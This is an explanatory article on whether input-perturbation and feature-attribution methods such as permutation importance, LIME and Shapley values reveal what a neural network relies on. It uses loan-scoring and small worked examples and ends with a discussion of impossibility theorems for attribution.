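# Do input-perturbation tests show what a neural network relies on?

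## What it means for a network to rely on an input

An input-perturbation test shows what a trained neural network responds to. The tester changes part of the input, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Modellers in engineering, economics and climate science examine large simulations in much the same way and call this sensitivity analysis. The method is especially attractive for neural networks because anyone who can run a network can run the test, even though nobody can read the network's reasons from the numbers inside it, which often run to billions.

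People use the results of input-perturbation tests to support claims such as "the model relies on income" or "the model ignores gender". Running a test is easier than establishing such a claim, partly because "relies on" has more than one meaning.

### The function, the data and the test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs for a set of examples come close to the known answers. After that the parameters stay put, and the network is a fixed function $f$: the same input always gives the same output. (A chatbot that words its answer differently each time is no exception. Its network computes the same probabilities for the next word, and a separate random draw picks the word.)

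A bank's loan model might take as inputs an applicant's income, the income tax they paid last year, their age and their debts. Its output is a score for how likely they are to repay. The target, which the score should predict, is whether they do repay.

Statisticians treat the bank's past customers as a sample from a distribution, an idealised population in which every combination of inputs and target has some probability. In that population, a high income with a high tax bill is common, and a high income with no tax bill is rare. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the process that generated the data from the function fitted to it, because a fact about one may not be a fact about the other.

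The basic test is to choose an input, replace its value, and measure the change in the output, or in the error if the tester knows the true answers. Any deliberate change to an input is a perturbation, and the size of the resulting change in output or error is the network's sensitivity to that input.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, illustrate the test with a hypothetical system that screens job applicants for a moving company. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate strongly with each other and with getting hired. The system approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's gender field with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. So the system was using lifting ability, although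 correlations alone would have pointed to gender as well. The difference matters legally because an American employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

Even in this simple case, the analyst had to choose what to measure. It could be the share of women approved, the decision about a single applicant, or the gap in approval rates between women and men. An input can matter a great deal for one of these and hardly at all for another.

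### Three questions in one word

*Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) lists three senses in which an input can be important, taken from Owen's earlier work with Jiang: it causally affects the real outcome, it affects the fitted function's output, or leaving it out makes the fit worse. A test that only runs the network cannot show whether an input is important in the first sense. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a network's inputs as causes of its output, but only within the technical system inside the computer. For example, if raising the tax figure given to a loan-scoring network raises the score, it does not follow that paying more tax would make anyone better at repaying a loan.

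For the network and its data, "reliance" can mean functional dependence, predictive information or attribution. The loan model shows how these differ. Suppose everyone in the country pays a quarter of their income in tax, and an applicant earns 40,000 euros and paid 10,000. The examples below show what three networks the bank might have ended up with do when a tester replaces the tax figure with the national average of 15,000.

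| Network | Score for the real applicant | Score with tax set to 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income only: income ÷ 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Tax only: tax ÷ 250 | 40 | 60 |
| Both: income ÷ 2,000 + tax ÷ 500 | 40 | 50 |

A network's formula functionally depends on an input if changing that input, with all the others held fixed, changes the output for at least one setting of the others. The income-only network does not depend on tax, but the other two do. All three give identical scores to every real applicant, so the bank could not tell from those scores which one it had.

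Predictive information is a property of the data and exists whether or not anyone trains a network. Tax paid is a good clue to repayment in all three rows, including the one where the network doesn't use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed the same thing with real records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from a health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. A scoring method that broke the links between inputs gave body mass index no credit, while one that preserved them gave it some, because body mass index correlates with inputs the model does use. Neither answer is wrong. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses stand-ins for a characteristic the lender removed might well want to see the credit that the unused input receives.

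The predictive information an input carries on its own is also easy to confuse with what it adds to the other inputs. Tax paid is informative on its own but adds nothing once the bank knows an applicant's income. The reverse can happen too, as in an example from Ewald and colleagues where the inputs amount to two fair coin tosses and the target is whether they came up different. Neither coin predicts the target alone, but together they determine it. Ewald and colleagues compare the choice between these two kinds of information to one facing a doctor with a panel of biomarkers, who may want to know which are associated with a disease or which the clinic could stop measuring.

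Scrambling an input can make a network's predictions worse even if the input carries no information about the target. Ewald and colleagues give an example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ always be equal, let the target $Y$ be independent of both, and let the model be $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On real data the output is always zero. With $Y$ and $x_1$ both having variance 1, the expected squared error is 1. If we replace $x_1$ with an independent draw from its own distribution, the two inputs no longer cancel, each adds its variance to the error, and the error rises to 3. By this measure $x_1$ looks important, though it carries no information about $Y$. A network can also have zero sensitivity to an informative input because it failed to learn from it.

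Attribution tries to explain a single output, such as this applicant's score of 40. Janzing and colleagues point out that such an explanation is incomplete until it specifies what the output is compared with. Relative to the national average income of 60,000, which the income-only network would score at 60, the applicant's income accounts for a shortfall of 20 points. Relative to an income of zero, it accounts for a gain of 40. The sign changes even though the network and the applicant stay the same. For someone who earns exactly 60,000, income contributes nothing relative to the average, even though it is the only input the network uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

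Which question matters depends on who is asking. Chen and colleagues argue that a declined borrower needs an explanation that is "true to the model", while a biologist searching for genes that affect a drug response needs one that is "true to the data". To illustrate the borrower's case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution score, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, and measured the change in predicted default risk. The risk fell much more with scores that broke the links between inputs than with scores that preserved them. This result was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the inputs, and the link-breaking score for an input is exactly the change in that sum when the input moves to its average. The experiment does show that an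 applicant who followed the link-preserving ranking would put effort into changing inputs that the model barely uses.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank uses the tax-only network and tells the applicant, "We declined you because your income is low." This is false as an account of the network, which has no income term, though a loan officer and the applicant would both find it sensible. If the bank had recorded the income wrongly, correcting it would not change the score.

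*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing models, gives the standard terms for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a sentence justifying each decision. That training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, whether or not they reflect the computation behind the decision.

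In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would be less harmful because it would make the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of testing whether explanations help people perform better, and they illustrate the problem with an invented system. It highlights random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve even though the highlights have no connection with how the model treated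 those words.

Perturbation tests measure the network itself rather than human opinion, but their scores may still not mean what people take them to mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that makes this checkable. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model encountered in training. The definition favours the team's own approach, since they built a language model to satisfy both conditions, but it is useful apart from that. A leave-one-out score is the change in output when one input alone is removed, so it trivially predicts the effect of that removal. It is an open question whether it also reliably predicts the effects of other changes, such as removing two inputs together.

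No such score will be right for every input, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep finding counterexamples to show that a method is not perfectly faithful. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is and find out for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use.

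### Redundancy and off-distribution inputs

Two difficulties recur in the evidence on these tests. The first is redundancy, which means that two or more inputs carry the same information, so that either can stand in for the other. Suppose a fourth loan network's score is whichever is larger, income ÷ 1,000 or tax ÷ 250. The applicant with an income of 40,000 and tax of 10,000 again gets 40. Halving either figure alone leaves the score at 40, because the other term still equals 40. Testing the inputs one at a time therefore shows no effect for either, and a reader would conclude that the network ignores what the applicant earns. Yet halving both figures lowers the score to 20. A tester who suspects redundancy can treat income and tax as a single input, as *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) suggests for strongly correlated predictors. This gives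 a fair measure of the network's dependence on the pair, but doesn't show how that dependence is divided between them.

An off-distribution input is one unlike those the network trained on. One example is the applicant in the table with an income of 40,000 and a tax bill of 15,000, who cannot exist under a flat tax of a quarter. The network never trained on such a case, so its output there is extrapolation and can be almost anything. Adding the term 0.01 × (tax − income ÷ 4) to the income-only network changes no decision about a real applicant, because the term is zero for all of them, but setting this applicant's tax to 15,000 then moves the score from 40 to 90. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, think that users cannot trust an explanation that rests on such combinations, which may be unlikely, physically impossible or even logically impossible.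 Janzing and colleagues would answer that the formula does contain tax, and that a test of functional dependence should detect it. Both positions are defensible, because the first concerns what makes a difference to the people being scored and the second concerns what the formula contains. However, a tester who uses only realistic inputs cannot find out whether the bank has the income-only or the tax-only network, because the two agree on every applicant who could exist. Telling them apart requires testing an impossible applicant.

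## How the methods alter inputs and score the result

The tester in the bank example replaced an applicant's tax figure with the national average and measured the change in the score. Another tester might use zero or a figure from another customer's file, or remove income at the same time. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 published methods that work by removing inputs and found that three choices define each method: what replaces a removed input, which output or error the tester measures, and how the measurements become a score. These choices can be combined in any way, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by doing so.

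A function with three inputs is small enough to test by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

In this example, all three inputs equal 1, so the output is 1.3. The first term is capped at 1, and either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone is enough to reach the cap, so the two are redundant here. For now, removing an input means setting it to 0. Each input can be kept or removed, which gives eight combinations.

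| Inputs kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1.3 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1.3 |
| all three | 1.3 |

### What replaces the input and what the tester measures

Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to supply something in its place. Write $S$ for the set of inputs kept and $\bar S$ for the rest. The simplest rule is to fix a replacement value $r$ for each input and compute

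$$F(x_S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

Common choices for $r$ are zero, the input's average, and a grey pixel. The tester can also draw replacements at random from real data and average the outputs, which gives $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The draws can come from the whole data set (marginal replacement) or only from cases that match the kept inputs (conditional replacement). The two methods give different results when inputs are correlated.

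Some replacements remove less than they seem to. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring part of a photograph leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, so the network still receives information the tester meant to remove.

Another method is to train a new network without the input. This avoids having to choose a replacement for it, but the predictions then come from a different network. Comparing the two networks measures how much the input improves prediction beyond the other inputs, but gives little evidence of how the original network used it.

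The second choice, what to measure, can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the true answer in the example is 1. Removing $x_3$ lowers the output from 1.3 to 1, so $x_3$ contributes +0.3 to the output. But removing it also cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0, so $x_3$ counts as harmful if the score is based on error. Testers can also add up errors over a whole data set to give each input a single score for the network.

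### The gradient and leave-one-out

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny perturbation. Add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to one input, divide the change in output by $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $x + \varepsilon e_i$ is the original input with $\varepsilon$ added to its $i$-th entry. In the example the gradient is (0, 0, 0.3). The first two entries are 0 because $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change in either input doesn't change the output. These zeros are the right answer for someone who wants to know whether small measurement errors in those inputs would affect the output.

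In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) describe software that computes this slope at every row of a data set and averages the results. They warn that users should first put the inputs on a common scale. Otherwise, an income recorded in cents gets a slope a hundred times smaller than the same income in euros. Averaging can also hide an input that raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

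Leave-one-out replaces an input completely:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } r_i)$$

On images, testers usually cover one patch at a time, which is called occlusion. The example again gives (0, 0, 0.3), this time because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant. Removing both together lowers the output by 1.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network with the same kind of cap to argue that gradients and single removals can underestimate inputs whose contribution has reached its limit. They are right if the scores are meant to divide the output among the inputs, but a score of zero correctly predicts how much the output changes when only $x_1$ is set to 0.

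Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares every unit in the network with its value on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the layers. If we write the capped term as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and use zeros as the reference, its basic rule gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The rule works less well on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where it attributes the whole output to whichever input is smaller, so they added a second rule for such cases.

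An older technique, which Pizarroso and colleagues call the profile method, moves one input through its range while holding the others at fixed levels. It would have exposed the redundancy, because moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 does not change the output when the other inputs are at 1 but raises it by 1 when they are at 0.

### Shuffling one column of the data

Permutation importance scores an input over a whole data set. The tester shuffles one column, so that each row gets some other row's value for that input, and measures how much the total error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the formula that Leo Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests, a type of model that averages many decision trees:

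$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows, $L$ is the error measure, $y_i$ is the true answer for row $i$, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is that row with column $j$ shuffled.

Applying this to the example takes more than one case, so suppose a data set contains every combination of 0s and 1s once, eight rows in all, and $f$ predicts each target exactly. Shuffling $x_1$ doesn't change the predictions in the four rows where $x_2$ is 1. In the other four, $x_1$ decides whether the capped term is 0 or 1, and the shuffled value is wrong half the time on average. The total squared error therefore rises from 0 to 2 on average. Shuffling $x_2$ gives the same result. Shuffling $x_3$ gives half of the eight rows the wrong value on average, and each of those predictions is off by 0.3, so the total is 0.36.

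So $x_1$ scores more than five times as high as $x_3$ here, although leave-one-out gave it zero. Leave-one-out covered only one case, in which $x_2$ was 1. Permutation importance also includes the cases where $x_2$ is 0 and the network can rely only on $x_1$. The size of the gap depends on the error measure. With absolute instead of squared errors, the totals are 2 and 1.2.

Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the average score over all shuffles is $2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the input's coefficient. An input with twice the coefficient of another and the same spread therefore gets four times the score. They advise against shuffling when inputs depend on one another, since shuffling a pregnancy column, for example, can produce records of pregnant men.

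A permutation score also describes only one network. Fisher (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defines "model class reliance" as the range of importance scores that an input gets across all the models of a chosen class that predict well. For the bank's tax figure, the range would run from zero in the income-only network to a high score in the tax-only one. The range is useful when nobody outside a company can run its model. Fisher used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how far models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race. When the tester can run the network, though, a wide range does not show where that network falls within it.

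### Removing inputs one after another

Input pruning applies leave-one-out repeatedly and makes each removal permanent. Economic forecasters were already using a version in the 1990s. Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, sets out the loop:

1. Train the network and save a copy.
2. Score every remaining input and delete the one with the lowest score.
3. Retrain the smaller network, starting from its current parameters.
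4. If the error is still below a chosen threshold, save the new network and return to step 2. Otherwise go back to the last saved copy and stop.

To avoid a separate run for each input, Mirkes estimates the effect of setting input $k$ to zero from the gradient of the error, as $|\partial L/\partial x_k \cdot x_k|$. The tester then averages this estimate over the training examples or takes the largest value. Mirkes also recommends averaging over several rounds of training, because the gradient can change a lot from one round to the next.

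In the example without retraining, a tester can score each input by actually removing it and measuring the drop in output. The first-round scores are (0, 0, 0.3), so $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie. If the tester breaks the tie by going in order, $x_1$ is removed first and the output stays at 1.3. The tester then has to recompute the scores. Removing $x_2$ would now lower the output by 1, while removing $x_3$ would lower it by 0.3. A tester willing to accept a drop of 0.3 removes $x_3$ next and keeps $x_2$.

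A tester who skipped the recomputation would have removed both zero-scoring inputs, and the output would have dropped to 0.3. Mirkes's gradient estimate would also have a problem in the second round. With $x_1$ at 0, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is exactly 1, the point where the cap takes effect. Increasing $x_2$ from there does nothing and decreasing it lowers the output, so no single slope describes both changes.

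The pruned list is a correct answer for someone who wants to collect less data, but it doesn't show that the original network ignored $x_1$. Breaking the tie the other way would have kept $x_1$ and removed $x_2$. Pizarroso and colleagues similarly criticize stepwise elimination in general, because the result may depend on the order of removal and on how training began. When the tester retrains after each removal, a surviving input may also matter more to the final network than it did to the original.

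### Fitting a line to many removals

Removing one part of the input at a time can miss the effects of parts acting together, so several methods test many combinations and summarise the results. The best known is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs for slightly altered versions of that input.

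First the tester describes the case as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as words in a text or patches in an image. Next come many random variants with some parts off, each of which the tester runs through the network. LIME then finds the linear model $g$ that best matches the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

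$D$ is the distance from the original input, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with that distance, and $\Omega$ penalizes longer explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

In the example we can run all eight combinations and drop $\Omega$. If $D^2$ is the number of inputs removed, each removal multiplies the weight by a constant $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. The fit gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of $q/(1+q)$ each and $x_3$ a score of 0.3. With $q = 1/2$, the scores are about (0.33, 0.33, 0.3). With $q = 1/3$, they are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), and $x_3$ ranks first. The ranking changes because the tester chose a more local explanation of the same function. As $q$ approaches zero, the scores approach those from leave-one-out.

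Covert and colleagues prove a general version of this connection. If only the full input and the inputs with one feature removed get weight, the linear fit reproduces leave-one-out exactly. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) in the example.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how such a fit can expose a bad model. Their classifier, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME explained one of its predictions by words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data support that explanation, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were about atheism. But LIME's explanations are limited to what its on-off list can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned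 photographs as retro, whose predictions can't be explained by the presence or absence of patches. ContextCite later applied a linear fit to passages in a language model's prompt.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them. Start with every input removed, restore the inputs one at a time in some order, and record how much the output rises when each one comes back. The Shapley value of an input is its average rise over all possible orders:

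$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_S)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

The three inputs can be restored in six different orders. In three of them, $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ and raises the output by 1, and in the other three it comes after $x_2$ and adds nothing. By symmetry, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each add 0.5 on average. Since $x_3$ adds 0.3 in every order, the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

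These scores add up to 1.3, the full difference between the output and its value with every input removed, while the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.3. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among scores that add up in this way and give absent inputs a score of zero, only Shapley values are also consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, that input's score does not fall. Shapley values are unique in this sense only after the tester has chosen what removing an input means.

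Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, because it accounts for interactions and divides up the whole output. It divides credit fairly among the inputs, but it does not predict the effect of any particular change. Here, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 if $x_2$ has already been removed and by 0 if it has not, so the Shapley value of 0.5 is wrong as a forecast in both cases. Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than other methods did, which is evidence that its scores are plausible but not that they are faithful.

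### Searching for a smallest sufficient subset

The search for a sufficient subset returns a list of inputs rather than scores. *What made you do this?* (2018) treats a decision as an output at or above a threshold $\tau$, and looks for a small set of inputs that keeps the output there when all other inputs are set to their replacement values. The search removes the least important input, retests the rest, and repeats until none are left. It then restores inputs in reverse order of removal until the output reaches $\tau$.

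With $\tau = 1$, the procedure removes $x_1$ from the example, then $x_3$, then $x_2$. Restoring $x_2$ gives an output of 1, so $x_2$ is a sufficient subset by itself. The procedure then sets $x_2$ aside, repeats the search on the other inputs, and finds that $x_1$ is a second sufficient subset. The list of subsets shows that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are redundant, since either is enough by itself.

The list of subsets shows less at other thresholds. With $\tau = 1.2$, the first subset is $x_2$ with $x_3$. This leaves only $x_1$, whose output of 1 is below the threshold, so the list omits $x_1$ with $x_3$, which would have worked equally well.

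Removing one input at a time can also miss the smallest subset. For example, $\max(0.9x_1,\; 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3)$ equals 1 at (1, 1, 1). If the threshold is 0.8 and the search removes $x_1$ first, the output stays at 1, so the search discards $x_1$ and returns $x_2$ and $x_3$, although $x_1$ alone gives 0.9.

A tester can instead look for the smallest set of inputs whose removal overturns the decision. For $\tau = 1$ in the original example, that set is $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, even though one input is enough to support the decision.

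### How many runs each method needs

The counts below are for one case with $d$ inputs and a fixed replacement value, except for permutation importance, which uses a data set of $N$ rows. The last column assumes $d = 30$ and $N = 1{,}000$.

| Method | Runs of the network | With 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | the same |
| Leave-one-out | $d + 1$ | 31 |
| Permutation importance, one shuffle per input | $N(d + 1)$ | 31,000 |
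| Removal one after another, without retraining | $d(d+1)/2 + 1$ | 466 |
| LIME | as many as the tester samples | for example 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ | about 1.07 billion |
| Smallest sufficient subset, exact search | up to $2^d$ | up to about 1.07 billion |

Computing the gradient takes little compute because the backward pass works from the output back to all the inputs at once, whereas every perturbation needs its own forward run. Mirkes's pruning loop uses a backward pass in the same way, with one forward and one backward pass per training example in each round, but it has to retrain the network after every removal. To save time, Mirkes suggests removing half the inputs at once and halving the number removed whenever the smaller network fails.

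Nobody computes exact Shapley values for a large network by running every combination. A thousand random orders of 30 inputs take about 30,000 runs and give an estimate. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets a similarly accurate estimate from fewer runs, using a linear fit like LIME's. It gives a combination that keeps $|S|$ of the $d$ inputs the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

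With this weight and no penalty, the coefficients fitted to all combinations are exactly the Shapley values, and those fitted to a sample approximate them.

The time each run takes also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, but needed about ten minutes for each image classified by Google's Inception network. Grouping inputs helps because it leaves fewer to perturb. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16, though the result can't show differences within a patch.

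### Changing the replacement value

So far, removal has meant setting an input to 0. In the table, only the replacement changes, while the function and the case stay the same. In the "random" row, each removed input becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tester averages the outputs.

| Replacement | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Smallest subset that keeps the output at 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
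| 0 | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | $x_1$ or $x_2$ |
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.15) | (0, 0, 0.15) | none needed |
| random 0 or 1 | (0, 0, 0.15) | (0.125, 0.125, 0.15) | any one input |
| −1 | (1, 1, 0.6) | (1.5, 1.5, 0.6) | all three |

The gradient stays at (0, 0, 0.3) throughout because it does not use a replacement value. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a weakness because the gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

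If the replacement value is 0.5, every method gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0, because two halves add up to 1 and the capped term stays at its limit even when both inputs are replaced. With a replacement value of −1, one remaining input can no longer make up for the loss of the other, so leave-one-out now gives each of them a score of 1. All these scores are correct, but they measure differences from different starting points, just as the applicant's income counted against them relative to the average and for them relative to zero.

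The rows for 0.5 and for random values show different Shapley values, even though the random values average 0.5. Substituting the average gives the same result as averaging over random draws if the function is linear, an assumption Lundberg and Lee state when they use this shortcut. The cap makes this function nonlinear. Random draws sometimes set both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0, which makes the capped term 0, but substituting 0.5 never does.

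*What made you do this?* uses averages as replacements because it aims to explain unusual decisions, for which an average input is a sensible comparison. In the 0.5 row, the decision is not unusual because the average input already gives 1.15, so the empty set is sufficient and there is nothing to explain.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they chose all zeros, because the images' background is zero. For DNA sequences they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. Zero is less neutral where it has its own meaning. In the bank's records, a debt of zero describes a customer who owes nothing, and the network will score it that way unless it learned in training to treat zero as missing.

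## What can be proved about inferring reliance

An attribution method gives one number per input. People usually want to know something further about the network, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score, or whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark in the corner of the image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for models as flexible as neural networks, a family of attribution methods that includes Shapley values cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than a coin flip.

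### Completeness, linearity and the bound

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over the replacement values:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-input functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, it gives each input the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a replacement input to the real one. For such a model, the two properties together fix the score of input $j$ at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$.

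The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the replacement values lie outside the neighbourhood the user wants to know about. Second, for any model in the class of possible models, the class also contains models that behave the same way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Large enough networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, meet this second condition because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

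Now suppose the user has to decide whether the network's output rises or falls as income increases slightly. They see the scores and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves chance. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" when the output does rise, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the output falls. (This is the medical-testing sense of "sensitivity", unrelated to a network's sensitivity to an input.) Both probabilities are for the worst case among all models in the class. The theorem states that

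$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect rule would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so a user can reach the limit while ignoring the scores.

### How the proof works

Two versions of the bank's network illustrate the idea. Both use only income, the applicant earns 40,000 euros, and the replacement value is the average income of 60,000. Network A is the income-only network from before. Network B gives the same output at 40,000 and at 60,000, but its output falls as income rises from 35,000 to 45,000, then climbs in a straight line until income reaches 60,000.

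| Income | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 35 | 45 |
| 40,000 (the applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 45,000 | 45 | 35 |
| 60,000 (the replacement) | 60 | 60 |
| Attribution to income | −20 | −20 |

A raise of 2,000 euros would help the applicant under network A and hurt them under network B, but the attribution is −20 for both. The attribution can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If we change network A outside the neighbourhood so that it outputs 20 at an income of 60,000, the attribution becomes +20, although the outputs for incomes between 35,000 and 45,000 are the same as before.

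The general proof does this for any distribution of replacement values. It constructs a model that has the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and follows a straight line outside it, with the slope set so that the average output gives the desired score. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have identical scores. If the user's rule returns "rises" with probability $h$ given those scores, it is right with probability $h$ about one model and $1 - h$ about the other. Sensitivity is therefore at most $h$ and specificity at most $1 - h$, so their sum is at most 1.

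The score of −20 is still a correct measure of how far this applicant falls short of the average one, but we cannot infer from it what a small raise would do. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine, where researchers used Shapley values to examine the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and took values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow.

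The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of attribution methods that meet its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### A simple curve and eight datasets

Network B is a contrived way to assess loans, but the problem also arises in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues study the curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$, a class too simple for the theorem to cover. They draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and explain the output at $x = 1$. They find that the score and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the replacement values is between 1/2 and 1.

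When $n = 2$ and the replacement values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 4. The slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. For every $a$ between 0.5 and 4, raising the input raises the output even though the score is negative, and a standard normal draw falls in that range 31% of the time. The proof requires the replacement values to average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. If the replacement were always 0.8, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time.

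The experiments used networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the network's true behaviour near each example, they made 20 copies of the example with one input shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them.

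They then tested two kinds of inference. They used whether an input's score exceeded a threshold to infer whether increasing that input raises the output. They also used the size of the score to infer whether the output responds strongly to the input at all. They plotted how often each rule was right and how often it raised a false alarm, using 40 thresholds.

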